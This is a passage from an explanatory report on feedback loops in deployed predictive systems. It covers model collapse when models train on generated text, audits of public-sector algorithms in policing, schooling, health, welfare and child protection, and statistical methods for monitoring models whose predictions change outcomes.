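A second test used pictures of people doing things such as cooking. For activities that skewed female, 70% of the people in the data were women, but the first model predicted women 90% of the time. With a δ of 20 percentage points, the limit allows bias to rise to 100%. After 16 rounds, the model predicted women 97% of the time when 80% of the labels came from the model, and 95% of the time when half did. For activities that skewed male, the model's predictions shifted further toward men.

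How the text is generated also matters. Taori and Hashimoto had GPT-2 complete sentences either by sampling words according to their probabilities or by beam search, which looks for the most probable wording. The average number of quotation marks per output, which they used as a sign of repetitive text, rose over the rounds from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. Shumailov and colleagues also used beam search, which may have made unusual text disappear faster in their experiment.

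Deliberately overfitting the beam-search model, so that it reproduced its training data more closely, reduced the final count from 5.7 to 0.8. But the model's writing became less coherent. Its memorisation rate also rose from 11% to 25%, which could reveal private information if the training data were patient records.

*Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) followed these effects over many generations of models and found that they can reduce accuracy, fairness and the representation of minority groups. One reason is that small groups, like the rare tumour, have fewer examples to lose.

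Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, measured gender bias in a small language model trained on 27,752 biographies from 28 professions. In each round, the model wrote continuations to the openings of real biographies and then trained on the results. The researchers scored the gap between men and women in how often the model identified their profession correctly:

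| | Real biographies only | After one generated round | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender gap score | 13.2 | 15.8 | 19.4 |
| General knowledge test | 42.1% | 42.0% | 32.1% |
| Perplexity on its own training text | 16.1 | 13.6 | 10.6 |

After one round, the gender gap had grown while the knowledge score had barely changed. Perplexity improved throughout because the researchers measured it on generated text, which was becoming more predictable. A developer who tracked only perplexity would have thought the model was getting better.

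The gap did not grow steadily in every version of the experiment. When the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round and ended at 13.5, close to where it started. The smaller gap was hardly a recovery, because by then the share of professions the model identified correctly had fallen from 80% to 72%.

### AI-written medical records

Medical notes are the best-documented route by which generated text could enter a public service's training data. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that 31.5% of US hospitals had deployed generative AI in clinical work and another 24.7% planned to do so soon. Drafts and summaries from these tools can remain in a patient's record for years. However, the figures do not measure what share of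 notes a model wrote.

The evidence of harm comes from laboratory experiments with archived records. None of them shows a working public system getting worse because it trained on its own text. The experiments also do not cover social-work records or benefit case summaries, where a loop would form only if staff stored AI drafts and the agency later trained on them.

He et al. trained GPT-2 on 216,307 chest X-ray reports. They then trained four more generations, each starting from the original GPT-2 and learning only from the previous generation's reports. The vocabulary shrank from 12,078 words to about 200, and masses, nodules and fractures disappeared from the sampled reports. In another experiment, models were given real X-rays but trained on generated reports. The rate at which they reported no acute findings despite life-threatening disease rose from 13.3% to 40.3%.

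The general decline in diagnostic performance is clearer than any single figure, as some of the results are hard to reconcile. In one analysis, detection of collapsed lungs fell from 82% to 30%. In another, the share of images in which the model reported a collapsed lung rose from 34% to 95%, even though it supposedly classified 95% of images as normal.

Vocabulary size can also be a misleading warning sign. In an experiment with a larger model and 1,000 eye-clinic notes, the number of different words more than tripled because irrelevant words appeared, while terms for types of glaucoma became much rarer.

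Adding real reports to each round's training data helped a great deal on one measure:

| Real share of training data | Perplexity on real reports in the fourth generation |
|---|---|
| 0% | 211.5 |
| 25% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 6.8 |
| 75% | 6.2 |

The original model scored about 5.4, so using 25% real data prevented nearly all of the damage. He and colleagues still recommend at least 50% to 75% real data, partly because other measures improved less. The model's reports used only 43 different words with 25% real data, compared with 62 with none. The generated text was also almost completely predictable, so the method of generating it was probably part of the problem, as with beam search. Using up to five times as much generated text made the results worse, raising perplexity to 346.6.

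No doctor corrected the reports before the next model was trained on them. Two physicians separately edited 100 generated discharge summaries. They rewrote 57% of the text from the first model, which had been trained on real summaries, and 88% of the text from the third and fourth generations. In a real hospital, such corrections would go into the record, so the next model's training data would include human edits. He and colleagues accept that contamination may be slower in practice, though busy doctors may also miss errors in fluent text.

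Mistakes can spread through a patient's file before anyone retrains a model. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) inserted AI-written text into the records of 300 patients and had other models summarise the records. AI summaries of earlier notes made the new summaries slightly worse, while copied human notes of the same length had little effect. Having a model reword the copied notes made no difference, so the cause was the content of the AI summaries.

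Liu and colleagues also added a tentative mention of a diagnosis that was absent from the record. Their main model repeated it in 24.6% of cases when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. The model nearly always described the diagnosis as possible, not confirmed. A clinician reviewed 24 of these cases and judged only 14 of the insertions to be genuine errors. The model repeated seven of those 14, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. If a hospital stores such a summary, its files will contain the unsupported diagnosis twice, as will any training set built from them.

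## Field studies and audits of systems in public use

Researchers build the feedback loop into simulations and laboratory experiments, but in a working public service it forms only if the system's decisions alter the records and someone then trains a model on those records. In this section, a loop is "demonstrated" if researchers have measured both steps and the resulting change in the new model. It is "inferred" if there is good reason to think both steps happened but nobody has measured the result, and "possible" if evidence for one of the steps is missing.

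None of six well-known systems has a demonstrated loop:

| System | Did its decisions alter later data? | Did anyone retrain a model on those data? | Did anyone measure harm? | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles crime forecasts | Probably, by preventing some crimes | Yes, every day | Arrests by ethnicity, but not stops or searches | Inferred |
| Wisconsin dropout warnings | No clear effect on graduation | Yes, every year | Accuracy by race, and the effect on graduation | Possible |
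| Scotland's SPARRA score | Probably, if GPs acted on it | Yes, when building version 4 | Error rates by group, but not effects on patients | Inferred |
| Rotterdam's welfare fraud model | Yes, by choosing whom to investigate | Not established | Unequal scores by ethnicity and gender | Possible |
| Amsterdam's welfare fraud model | Only during a pilot | No, the city abandoned it | Wrong flags by group | Possible, but never closed |
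| Allegheny County's child-protection score | Probably, by affecting who gets an investigation | Yes, in a later version | Disparities by race, and links with injuries | Inferred |

### Crime forecasts in Los Angeles

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. The trial tested the same kind of earthquake-style algorithm that Lum and Isaac later applied to Oakland's drug records. For each shift, the algorithm and a police analyst each marked 20 boxes, 150 metres across, as likely places for burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles. A random draw decided which map officers used that day. The maps looked alike, and the officers did not know there were two kinds. They patrolled the boxes whenever they had time.

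The software retrained at 4 a.m. every day on the previous 365 days of crime reports, which patrols could affect by preventing crimes. Mohler and colleagues estimated that every 1,000 minutes of patrol in the algorithm's boxes prevented about one crime. At average patrol levels, that came to 4.3 crimes per division per week, or 7.4% of the total. Patrols in the analysts' boxes had no statistically significant effect.

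The estimate is uncertain, since its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 14%. The random draw decided only which map officers used, not how long they spent in the boxes. Officers have more free time on days with fewer emergency calls, and those days may have less crime anyway, so more patrol time could coincide with less crime even if patrols prevented none.

Directly comparing days that used the algorithm's map with days that used the analyst's avoids this problem, but shows almost no difference. In the Foothill division, 346 of the targeted crimes occurred on 62 algorithm days and 347 on 62 analyst days. In North Hollywood, the daily averages were 8.7 and 8.9, respectively. The trial was too small to detect a modest advantage for either map. Three researchers, two of whom had worked on the trial, acknowledged in a later paper that it did not establish that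 the algorithm prevented more crime than the analysts.

Five of the original study's seven authors had ties to PredPol, two as co-founders and three as advisers. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* says this conflict of interest is a reason for some caution about the result. It also describes a randomised trial of a different forecasting model in Shreveport, Louisiana, which found no meaningful fall in property crime.

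The Los Angeles trial included an unusual check on how patrols affect a forecast's apparent accuracy. If patrols prevent crimes in the boxes the algorithm marks, its forecast will look less accurate when police use it. In the Southwest division, the algorithm's boxes contained 4.7% of crimes (46 of nearly 1,000) on days when officers used the analyst's map, and 3.9% (38 of nearly 1,000) on days when they used the algorithm's. Chance alone could easily produce such a difference.

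If patrols prevented crime, a well-patrolled box would have fewer crime reports, fall in the ranking and eventually lose its patrols. If this feedback occurred in Los Angeles, it was slow. On average, 97% of the algorithm's boxes in Southwest appeared again the next day and 62% were still there 30 days later, compared with 27% and 3% of the analyst's boxes. Mohler and colleagues note that their model does not account for police intervention and suggest adding patrol times and locations to future versions.

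The trial could not isolate the cumulative effect of retraining, because records from days when officers used the algorithm's map and days when they used the analyst's map went into the same file. Any distortion caused by the algorithm's patrols would have affected its forecasts on all later days, whichever map officers used. Measuring the cumulative effect would require separate areas, each with its own patrol rule and records, and enough time for their forecasts to diverge.

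### Arrests inside the predicted boxes

Critics of predictive policing worry more about a self-fulfilling loop, in which officers make more arrests wherever the software sends them. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, examined arrests during the Los Angeles trial. Across each division as a whole, the number of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Inside the boxes, it did:

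| Division | Arrests in analyst's boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

The North Hollywood figures are adjusted for the smaller number of days on which the algorithm's map was used. Overall, the algorithm's boxes had nearly twice as many arrests, but they also had more reported crime. Arrests per crime were significantly lower in Foothill and about the same elsewhere, so Brantingham and colleagues suggest that the extra arrests reflect the algorithm's better choice of locations.

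This is plausible, but it depends on how the crimes came to be recorded. The totals cover every type of crime, including types that officers often discover themselves. If patrols increased both discoveries and arrests, the ratio between them could stay the same even though the patrols had generated extra records. Arrests per minute of patrol were roughly 70% higher in the algorithm's boxes, where officers spent an average of 617 minutes a day, than in the analysts' boxes, where they spent 552.

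These arrests could not directly affect the forecasts, because the software used reports of burglary and vehicle crime, not arrests. A police force that trained the same software on arrests would feed the increase in arrests back into it. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses data on arrests or on crimes that police have discretion over. Their results therefore do not contradict the Oakland simulations, which used drug records.

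The paper found no significant difference in the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested, but few arrests took place inside the boxes. In Southwest, where most of them occurred, Black people made up 70% of those arrested in the analyst's boxes and 76% in the algorithm's. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval for this difference from 4 percentage points lower in the algorithm's boxes to 17 points higher, so a substantial increase remains possible.

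The comparison also cannot reveal a bias that the algorithm and the analysts share. Only about 1.6% of the Los Angeles police's contacts with the public result in arrest, and the study had no data on stops, searches or brief detentions. Brantingham and colleagues think it improbable that these increased without affecting arrests, but they could not check.

### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) estimated how likely pupils in grades 5 to 8 were to finish high school on time. Twice a year, schools received a list that labelled each pupil green, yellow or red, as The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) describes. Red meant a high risk of dropping out. The state recommended that schools help these pupils first, but did not require it.

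Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied nearly a decade of the system's data in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. Perdomo and co-author Hardt had also helped develop the theory of performative prediction. Each year the state trained a new model for each grade on the five most recent cohorts with known graduation outcomes, so any effect of the scores on graduation would take years to reach the training data. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21 was trained on pupils who were in eighth grade from 2011–12 to 2015–16. The earliest available scores date from 2013–14, so three of these five cohorts had received them. If the same delay applied every year, the 2018–19 model was the first trained on any pupils with scores, and the 2022–23 model was the first trained only on such pupils.

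Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design to find out whether the labels changed graduation rates. The state set a cutoff for each label, so two pupils with almost identical scores could receive different labels. If these pupils are alike in other ways, a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff must come from the label.

Pupils just inside the high-risk group were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate on time than those just outside it. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 11.6, so the label may have had no effect or a slightly harmful one. Including pupils twice as far from the high-risk cutoff halved the estimate to 2.4 points. Moving from low to moderate risk had an estimated effect of 2.2 points, also with an interval that includes zero.

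A second test checked whether DEWS scores helped predict graduation beyond the facts used to calculate them. The formula changed each year, so pupils with the same characteristics could receive different scores in different years. If the scores affected graduation, adding them to a new model should have made it more accurate, but doing so made practically no difference. Perdomo and colleagues warn that the yearly changes may have been too small or not random enough for the test to work.

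Just under 70% of high-risk pupils graduated on time. If the high-risk label raised that rate by 5 points, about 65% would have graduated on time without it. A model retrained on these pupils would learn the higher rate, and some pupils just below the cutoff would lose the label and the help that comes with it. Most high-risk pupils would keep the label, because a 5-point change is too small to move them past the cutoff. The loop would therefore be much weaker than in the earlier example of follow-up calls, where retraining took every patient off the list.

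If the label has no effect, there is no loop through graduation and retraining does no damage, but the pupils do not benefit either. Perdomo and colleagues say that a high-risk prediction ought to be self-negating, because the label is meant to get help to a pupil who would otherwise drop out. A system that achieves this will distort its own training data, so undistorted data may be a sign that the system is not helping.

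DEWS also shows how a simple comparison of predictions and outcomes can mislead. Its scores consistently understated pupils' chances of graduating, as they would if the warnings worked. White pupils with a score of about 0.35 graduated about 80% of the time, a difference of 45 points. The confidence interval for the high-risk label's effect on graduation has an upper limit of less than 12 points, although that estimate applies only to pupils near the cutoff. Unless the label helped the lowest-scoring pupils far more, most of the gap must have another cause.

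The same miscalibration affected which pupils would be helped first. Non-white pupils with scores near 0.6 also graduated about 80% of the time, so a school that helped its lowest-scoring pupils first would reach white pupils before non-white pupils at equal risk. Perdomo and colleagues could not tell whether this had widened the gap in graduation rates.

The labels might also have been self-fulfilling. Privacy International's *Wisconsin schools use early warning system to identify potential dropouts* summarises The Markup's finding that the labels may have given teachers a worse impression of pupils, especially pupils of colour. The high-risk label was estimated to raise graduation among non-white pupils by 1.8 points, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 7 points to a rise of nearly 11, so the estimate neither confirms nor rules out a self-fulfilling effect.

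The effect may be weak partly because a pupil's chance of graduating depends so much on the school. A model that used only facts about schools and districts was nearly as good at finding pupils who needed help as one that also used individual records. Among the 11% of pupils each model rated most at risk, the on-time graduation rate was 68% for the first model and 61% for the second. In Hardt's terms, much of the prediction comes from a stable signal, because school and district conditions change slowly and a label on one pupil does little to alter them. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predictions for whole schools or districts would also be a more practical way to improve graduation rates.

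### Scotland's emergency-admission score

Scotland has used SPARRA, a risk score for emergency hospital admission, since 2006. Version 3 came into use in 2012/13, and its developers fitted its formula only once. GPs could see the scores and at one time had an incentive to review patients with scores between 40 and 60, according to *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*.

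Version 4 learned to predict admissions and deaths that all occurred while version 3 was in use. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* explains that version 4 may therefore underestimate the risk of patients whose GPs had responded to version 3, much as in the earlier drug example. The developers could not measure how often this had happened, because GPs throughout Scotland had access to version 3's scores and there was no record of how patients would have fared without them.

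SPARRA's developers tested whether a model becomes less accurate if nobody updates it. They trained one as of May 2014, then used it to calculate new scores on five dates between May 2015 and May 2017. It showed no significant loss of accuracy. Scores that were calculated once and never refreshed did become less accurate, because patients' circumstances changed.

This result is good evidence against rapid drift, but it provides little evidence about version 3's influence. GPs saw version 3's scores both when the training data were collected and throughout the test period, and they never saw the test model's. If their response to version 3's scores was roughly constant, it would have affected both sets of data equally, and the model would have seemed stable however large the effect was.

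Version 3's influence also complicates the comparison between the two versions. The developers compared the 50,000 people each version rated most at risk. Version 4's group included about 4,000 more people who went on to have an emergency admission or die within the year. But if a GP responded to a high version 3 score with help that kept the patient out of hospital, that score counts as a mistake. Version 4 was trained on data in which such patients had stayed well, so it could rank them lower and appear more accurate. Its more flexible methods and more detailed use of prescriptions and diagnoses may well account for most of the improvement, but some of it could come from admissions that version 3 helped prevent.

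Two findings give weak evidence about the size of version 3's influence. *Differential behaviour* found that in 2016, about four years after deployment, version 3's predictions still generally matched actual admission rates across different groups. Work by van Amsterdam and colleagues suggests that a score that stays this accurate has probably not changed outcomes much, although an outside trend could have hidden an effect. However, version 4's predictions improved most on version 3's for patients with a risk of around 50%, the middle of the range that GPs had an incentive to review. Extra care for these patients might explain this, but so might version 3's simpler formula.

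The developers proposed showing GPs only the higher of the old and new scores. They considered it impractical to have GPs act on the old score and then the new one, a remedy Liley and colleagues had discussed. If version 3 gave a patient 40% and version 4 gave 24%, the GP would see 40%. This protects patients whose risk looks low only because GPs intervened after seeing version 3's score, and it slightly reduces accuracy. But it also preserves version 3's overestimates. If a new drug had reduced the patient's risk to 24%, the GP would still see 40%. If developers applied the same rule to versions 5 and 6, each could raise a patient's score but never lower it.

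### Welfare fraud in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Dutch cities re-examine some welfare recipients to check that they are still entitled to their benefits. In 2017, Rotterdam began using a risk model to help choose whom to re-examine. According to a document from Gemeente Rotterdam, the city government, the model was one of several selection methods, and developers trained and tested it on historical data.

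Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI* reports that those data covered only recipients whom the city had already re-examined. If officials had checked some groups more often or for different reasons, the model learned from those choices. The article says that data on all recipients would have been more appropriate. But that alone would not solve the problem, because the city does not know which of the other recipients broke the rules. If it recorded them all as compliant, it would create the same false zeros as in the earlier benefits example.

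*Gekleurde technologie* (2021), a report by Rotterdam's audit office (Rekenkamer Rotterdam), found that recipients could not properly see how the algorithm contributed to their selection. It also warned that variables such as low literacy could lead to biased results and that the city had too few safeguards against this. The city accepted all six recommendations and stopped using the algorithm that year.

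Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group, later obtained the model and its training data and reconstructed it with WIRED magazine. According to their account, published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, being a parent, a woman, young or not fluent in Dutch affected a person's score. They concluded that the model was inaccurate and discriminated by ethnicity and gender. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* says that from 2018 the city investigated thousands of people with high scores and ended benefits for hundreds.

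The model influenced which cases had a recorded outcome. If the city had retrained it on those cases, groups with high scores would have supplied a growing share of the training data, as in the benefits example. The published findings show that the original training data were selective and that the scores were unequal. This bias was present from the first version, so it is not evidence of a feedback loop. Rotterdam's other selection methods would have weakened any loop by adding cases that the model had not chosen.

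Feedback can also enter through a model's inputs. Algorithm Audit's *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, the advice of a Dutch commission on profiling for re-examinations of social assistance benefits, suggests that cities may use missed appointments and reminders to provide information. Both are easier to explain than the complex models the commission advised against. But a re-examination can involve appointments and requests for documents, which give people more chances to miss an appointment or need a reminder. Unless the city adjusts for this, being re-examined once could raise a person's score the next time, even if the formula never changes.

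Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the city's attempt at a fairer model, called Smart Check. The city trained the model on past investigations and adjusted the data to even out wrongful flags between groups. When it tested the model on new applications in 2023, wrongful flags were again uneven, but affected different groups. The adjustment may not have carried over because it was based on people whom investigators had chosen, rather than on everyone who applied. The city abandoned the model after the pilot, so it never trained a successor on the results.

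Some systems fail because they are unreliable, which can harm people even without a feedback loop. The Dutch municipality of Nissewaard stopped using its welfare algorithm after the research institute TNO found that it gave different results for the same input, according to a ministerial answer to the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of parliament.

A system that doesn't learn from its own decisions can still influence what a government knows. LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* describes a 2026 study by Cordella and Gualdi of Peru's household targeting system, which classifies households to decide who qualifies for support. They argue that such systems can change how a government defines a social problem and who deserves help. This is a broader kind of performativity, and it would become a feedback loop only if the classifications shaped the data used for later ones.

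### Child protection in Allegheny County

Since 2016, staff who take reports of suspected child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports to investigate. It gives a score from 1 to 20, based mainly on the estimated chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again if the county did not investigate.

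The main label is therefore partly the agency's own later decision, which creates the same problem as inspections did in the benefits example. If the county investigates one group of families more often than another group in the same circumstances, it will remove more children from the first group, and a model trained on all the cases will rate that group as riskier.

The political scientist Virginia Eubanks argues that the tool predicts how the community and the authorities will behave, not whether a child will suffer abuse. Researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union criticise its use of records that families cannot change, such as past contact with the justice system. A count of earlier reports or investigations can also create a feature loop.

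The developers reply that removal is a serious outcome that requires a court's approval, and that hospital records offer an independent check. They found that children with high scores were more likely to receive hospital treatment for injuries. This is useful evidence that the score reflects more than the agency's habits, since hospitals record injuries whether or not the county investigates, but it does not show how much the tool has altered later removal data. The county limits the tool's most direct influence on removals by not showing the score to the staff who investigate. The score can still affect removals by determining which families are investigated, so a loop is a reasonable inference once developers retrain on cases screened with the tool, though its size is unknown.

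### Why field proof is scarce

To demonstrate a loop, researchers need to know what would have happened without the system, which public services rarely record. Scotland gave all its GPs access to SPARRA, so there is no group without access for comparison. Rotterdam has no verified outcomes for recipients it did not check. A service can create the missing records by checking some cases at random or withholding the score for some people, but it has to plan this in advance.

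Agencies often do not record how they respond to a system's predictions. Wisconsin ran its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) from 2012 to 2023 without systematically collecting data on what schools did for pupils labelled high-risk, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). About two-thirds of districts logged in to see the scores each year, but a login does not show whether anyone helped a pupil. If a school's graduation rate improves, researchers cannot tell whether the scores changed what staff did.

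Even with good records, modest effects are hard to detect. The Wisconsin estimate of 4.8 points came from 1,888 pupils near the cutoff. A study would need about four times as many pupils to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Measuring the feedback would be harder still, because researchers would also have to measure how much the effect had changed the next model. In Wisconsin, they would have had to wait about five years for each cohort's outcomes to reach the training data.

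Outsiders have trouble getting the models and training data they would need to study feedback. The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) describes how journalists investigating welfare algorithms sent freedom-of-information requests to governments across Europe. Rotterdam was the only city to hand over its model file, after a year of negotiations, and it released the training data by accident, in the source code of some charts. A study of feedback would need the model file and training data for at least two successive versions, and the decisions made between them.

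Many agencies have not carried out simpler checks. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency, CNAF, said it had never audited its model for bias. The Netherlands' national audit office, the Algemene Rekenkamer, found in *Algoritmes getoetst* that some public bodies could not be sure their algorithms gave the same results for everyone. A one-off audit can find unequal treatment, but to trace it to a feedback loop, auditors would also need to know how the inequality changed between versions of the model.

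## Tests of monitoring when the model changes the outcome

A one-off audit describes a system at a single date, but drift and feedback can take years to develop. Agencies also need post-deployment monitoring, measuring a system continuously or at intervals after it enters use. Many of the standard methods come from factories, where checking a product does not change it. They work less well when a prediction leads someone to prevent the predicted outcome.

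### What an agency can watch

An agency can watch six things, from the data that enter the model to the effects on people:

| What to watch | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Patients' average age, or the share of records without a blood test | A change in how the inputs relate to the outcome |
| Distribution of scores | The share of people above the cutoff | Errors that leave the overall distribution the same |
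| Accuracy and calibration | The share of flagged cases that have the outcome | The effect of the response to the score |
| Errors by subgroup | Wrongful flags by age or ethnicity | Problems in groups that are small or unrecorded |
| Officials' responses | How often and how soon staff act on a flag | Whether the action helped |
| Effects on people | Admissions, injuries or benefits wrongly stopped | How much of a change the system caused |

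Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 works and found that techniques for tracking performance and drift were much more mature than those for tracking responsible use, which includes fairness.

Officials' responses to a model are worth monitoring even if the agency cares only about accuracy. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) describes TREWS, a hospital sepsis warning system. Clinicians' willingness to engage with its alerts depended on their earlier experience with them. If their trust grows, they will treat more of the flagged patients, and the recorded outcomes will change even if the model and the patients stay the same. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI after deployment, tracks missing inputs and data delays, which can be signs that staff have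 changed how they work.

### A statistic for input drift

The standardised mean difference is a simple measure of how far an input has moved:

(new mean − old mean) / standard deviation

For a yes-or-no input, the mean is p, the share of people with a "yes". The standard deviation is the square root of the average of p × (1 − p) over the two periods. If the share of patients who had a telephone consultation rises from 20% to 25%, the difference is 0.05 and the standard deviation is about 0.42, so the statistic is 0.12. A rise to 23% would give 0.07.

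Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, treated standardised differences of 0.1 or more in either direction as large. They studied a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate the risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days for more than 5 million veterans. A significance test would be a poor guide at that scale. With 5 million records in each period, even a rise from 20% to 20.1% would be statistically significant, but the standardised difference would be only 0.0025.

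Between 2016 and 2020, 19 of the score's inputs shifted markedly, including hospital admissions, office visits and telephone consultations. Most of the change came in the final year, during the pandemic. The researchers then rebuilt the model on the 2016 records without the inputs they suspected of causing the decline in performance, but the new model deteriorated just as much. The statistic had detected real changes in the data but had not identified the cause of the decline.

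### Control charts and cumulative sums

A control chart plots a measurement over time against a limit, and the agency investigates when the measurement crosses it. Suppose a benefits office checks 100 flagged claims a month and usually finds errors in about 40. Chance alone gives this count a standard deviation of about 4.9. A common rule sets the limit three standard deviations from the usual value, so the office would investigate if it found errors in 25 claims or fewer.

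This rule is slow to detect small changes. If the model deteriorates and the average falls to 34, a month with 25 or fewer is still unusual, so the office would wait more than two years on average for an alarm.

The cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page described in 1954, adds up small shortfalls instead of judging each month separately. Each month, the office calculates

new total = old total + (40 − errors found) − 3

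and resets the total to zero if it is negative. Subtracting 3 stops ordinary fluctuations from building up. The office investigates when the total passes 20:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 41 | 36 | 33 | 35 | 32 | 37 | 31 | 34 |
| Running total | 0 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 12 | 12 | 18 | 21 |

No month comes close to 25 errors, but the total passes the limit in month 8. On average, this CUSUM would detect the fall to 34 in about seven months. With no real change, either rule would give a false alarm less than once in 50 years. A lower limit would detect changes sooner but cause more false alarms.

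### Correct warnings that look like mistakes

The benefits office can use these charts because checking a claim does not change whether it contained an error. A health service has a harder problem because acting on a prediction can change the outcome. In the earlier example, follow-up calls reduced admissions among 100 flagged patients from 40 to 24. A chart with an expected count of 40 would set off an alarm in the first month, even though the model was as accurate as before and the calls had caused the fall.

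The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the outcome, and the negative predictive value is the share of unflagged cases that do not have it. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) explains that when clinicians mostly treat high-risk patients, the observed positive predictive value is too low and the observed negative predictive value is too high.

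Suppose the service also has 900 unflagged patients, of whom 45 would have an emergency admission without help. The true negative predictive value is 95%. GPs notice that 100 of these patients look unwell and call them, which cuts the admissions in that group from 20 to 10. The records now contain 35 admissions among the 900, for a negative predictive value of 96.1%. Leaving out the patients who got a call makes the bias worse, because the GPs picked out the sickest. The other 800 have 25 admissions, which gives 96.9%.

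Resetting the chart to expect 24 admissions among the flagged patients would stop the false alarms, but the service could then miss a real failure. Suppose the model deteriorates until its flagged patients have only a 30% risk without help, while a staff shortage means nurses reach 40 of them instead of 80. If a call still halves the risk, 6 of those 40 and 18 of the other 60 go into hospital. The total is still 24, so the chart shows no change even though both the model and the service have got worse.

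A silent trial gives an unbiased baseline for a model's performance, because nobody acts on the predictions. According to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, the trial's length depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. If the model then goes live and prompts effective treatment, its positive predictive value will fall below the trial's figure, and the model will seem to have suddenly become worse.

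### A national score with stable accuracy

The veterans' score showed the pattern that effective action would produce. Among the 10% of veterans with the highest scores, the positive predictive value fell from 18.3% in 2016 to 14.3% in 2020. The negative predictive value for the rest rose from 97.8% to 98.3%. Overall accuracy was 89.9% in both years, and the AUC was also stable. An agency that monitored only accuracy and AUC would have missed the fall in positive predictive value, which Kolla and colleagues equate to about 18,000 extra false positives.

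The fall could mean that doctors had become better at helping high-scoring veterans, but the study did not test this. It attributes the change partly to a drop in the rate of admission or death, from 3.8% of veterans to 3.0%. The published figures support a cause other than the score, because admissions and deaths fell by about a fifth among both flagged and unflagged veterans, and care prompted by high scores should have mainly helped the flagged group. This evidence is not conclusive, since doctors may also have helped veterans just below the cutoff.

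The same problem affects a measure of care quality based on the score. The share of flagged veterans who received a palliative care visit stayed between 2.6% and 2.9% from 2018 to 2020. Among those who received a visit, the share of false positives rose from 61% to 69%. Visits may have increasingly gone to veterans at lower risk. But a visit that prevented an admission would also have turned a correct warning into a false positive.

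### A CUSUM for patients without extra treatment

In their 2022 paper, Feng and colleagues monitor only patients who received standard care, because no extra treatment had altered their outcomes. Doctors mostly give extra treatment to people with high scores, so the remaining patients are not typical, and their average error rate can change when doctors rely on the model more or less. The researchers avoid this problem by comparing patients with the same score. For example, they check whether 40% of the standard-care patients with a score of 40% still have the outcome.

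The comparison is valid under either of two assumptions:

- **No unrecorded influence.** Among patients with the same score, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. Analysts can also take account of other recorded facts that doctors use.
- **Constant bias.** Doctors may use unrecorded information, as long as the bias it causes does not change over time.

To see how the second works, suppose patients with a 40% score have a 40% risk overall, but those left untreated have a 35% risk because doctors treat the patients who look sickest. The rate among untreated patients later rises to 45%. If the 5-point gap hasn't changed, the risk for everyone with that score must have risen to 50%. The method can detect this 10-point rise even if nobody knows the size of the gap.

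This CUSUM has a dynamic limit, which changes as patients arrive. A computer simulates many histories using the real patients' scores, with outcomes that follow the original relation between score and risk. It then sets the limit so that only a planned share of these histories has crossed it so far. If the target false-alarm rate is 10%, a tenth of them will have crossed it by the end of the monitoring period. This method allows for changes in the mix of patients and for uncertainty about the model's initial accuracy.

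In simulations, the false-alarm rate was too high when the researchers had few patients from whom to estimate initial accuracy, but it approached the 10% target as that number grew. They also tested models that retrained continually while nothing else changed:

| Retrained model | Alarm rate, monitoring risk in percentage points | Alarm rate, monitoring log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | About 10% | 16% |
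| Gradient-boosted trees | 19% | 24% |

Log odds are a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The boosted trees, a more complex kind of model, caused more alarms because their predictions did not stay perfectly calibrated, so small but real errors triggered some of those alarms.

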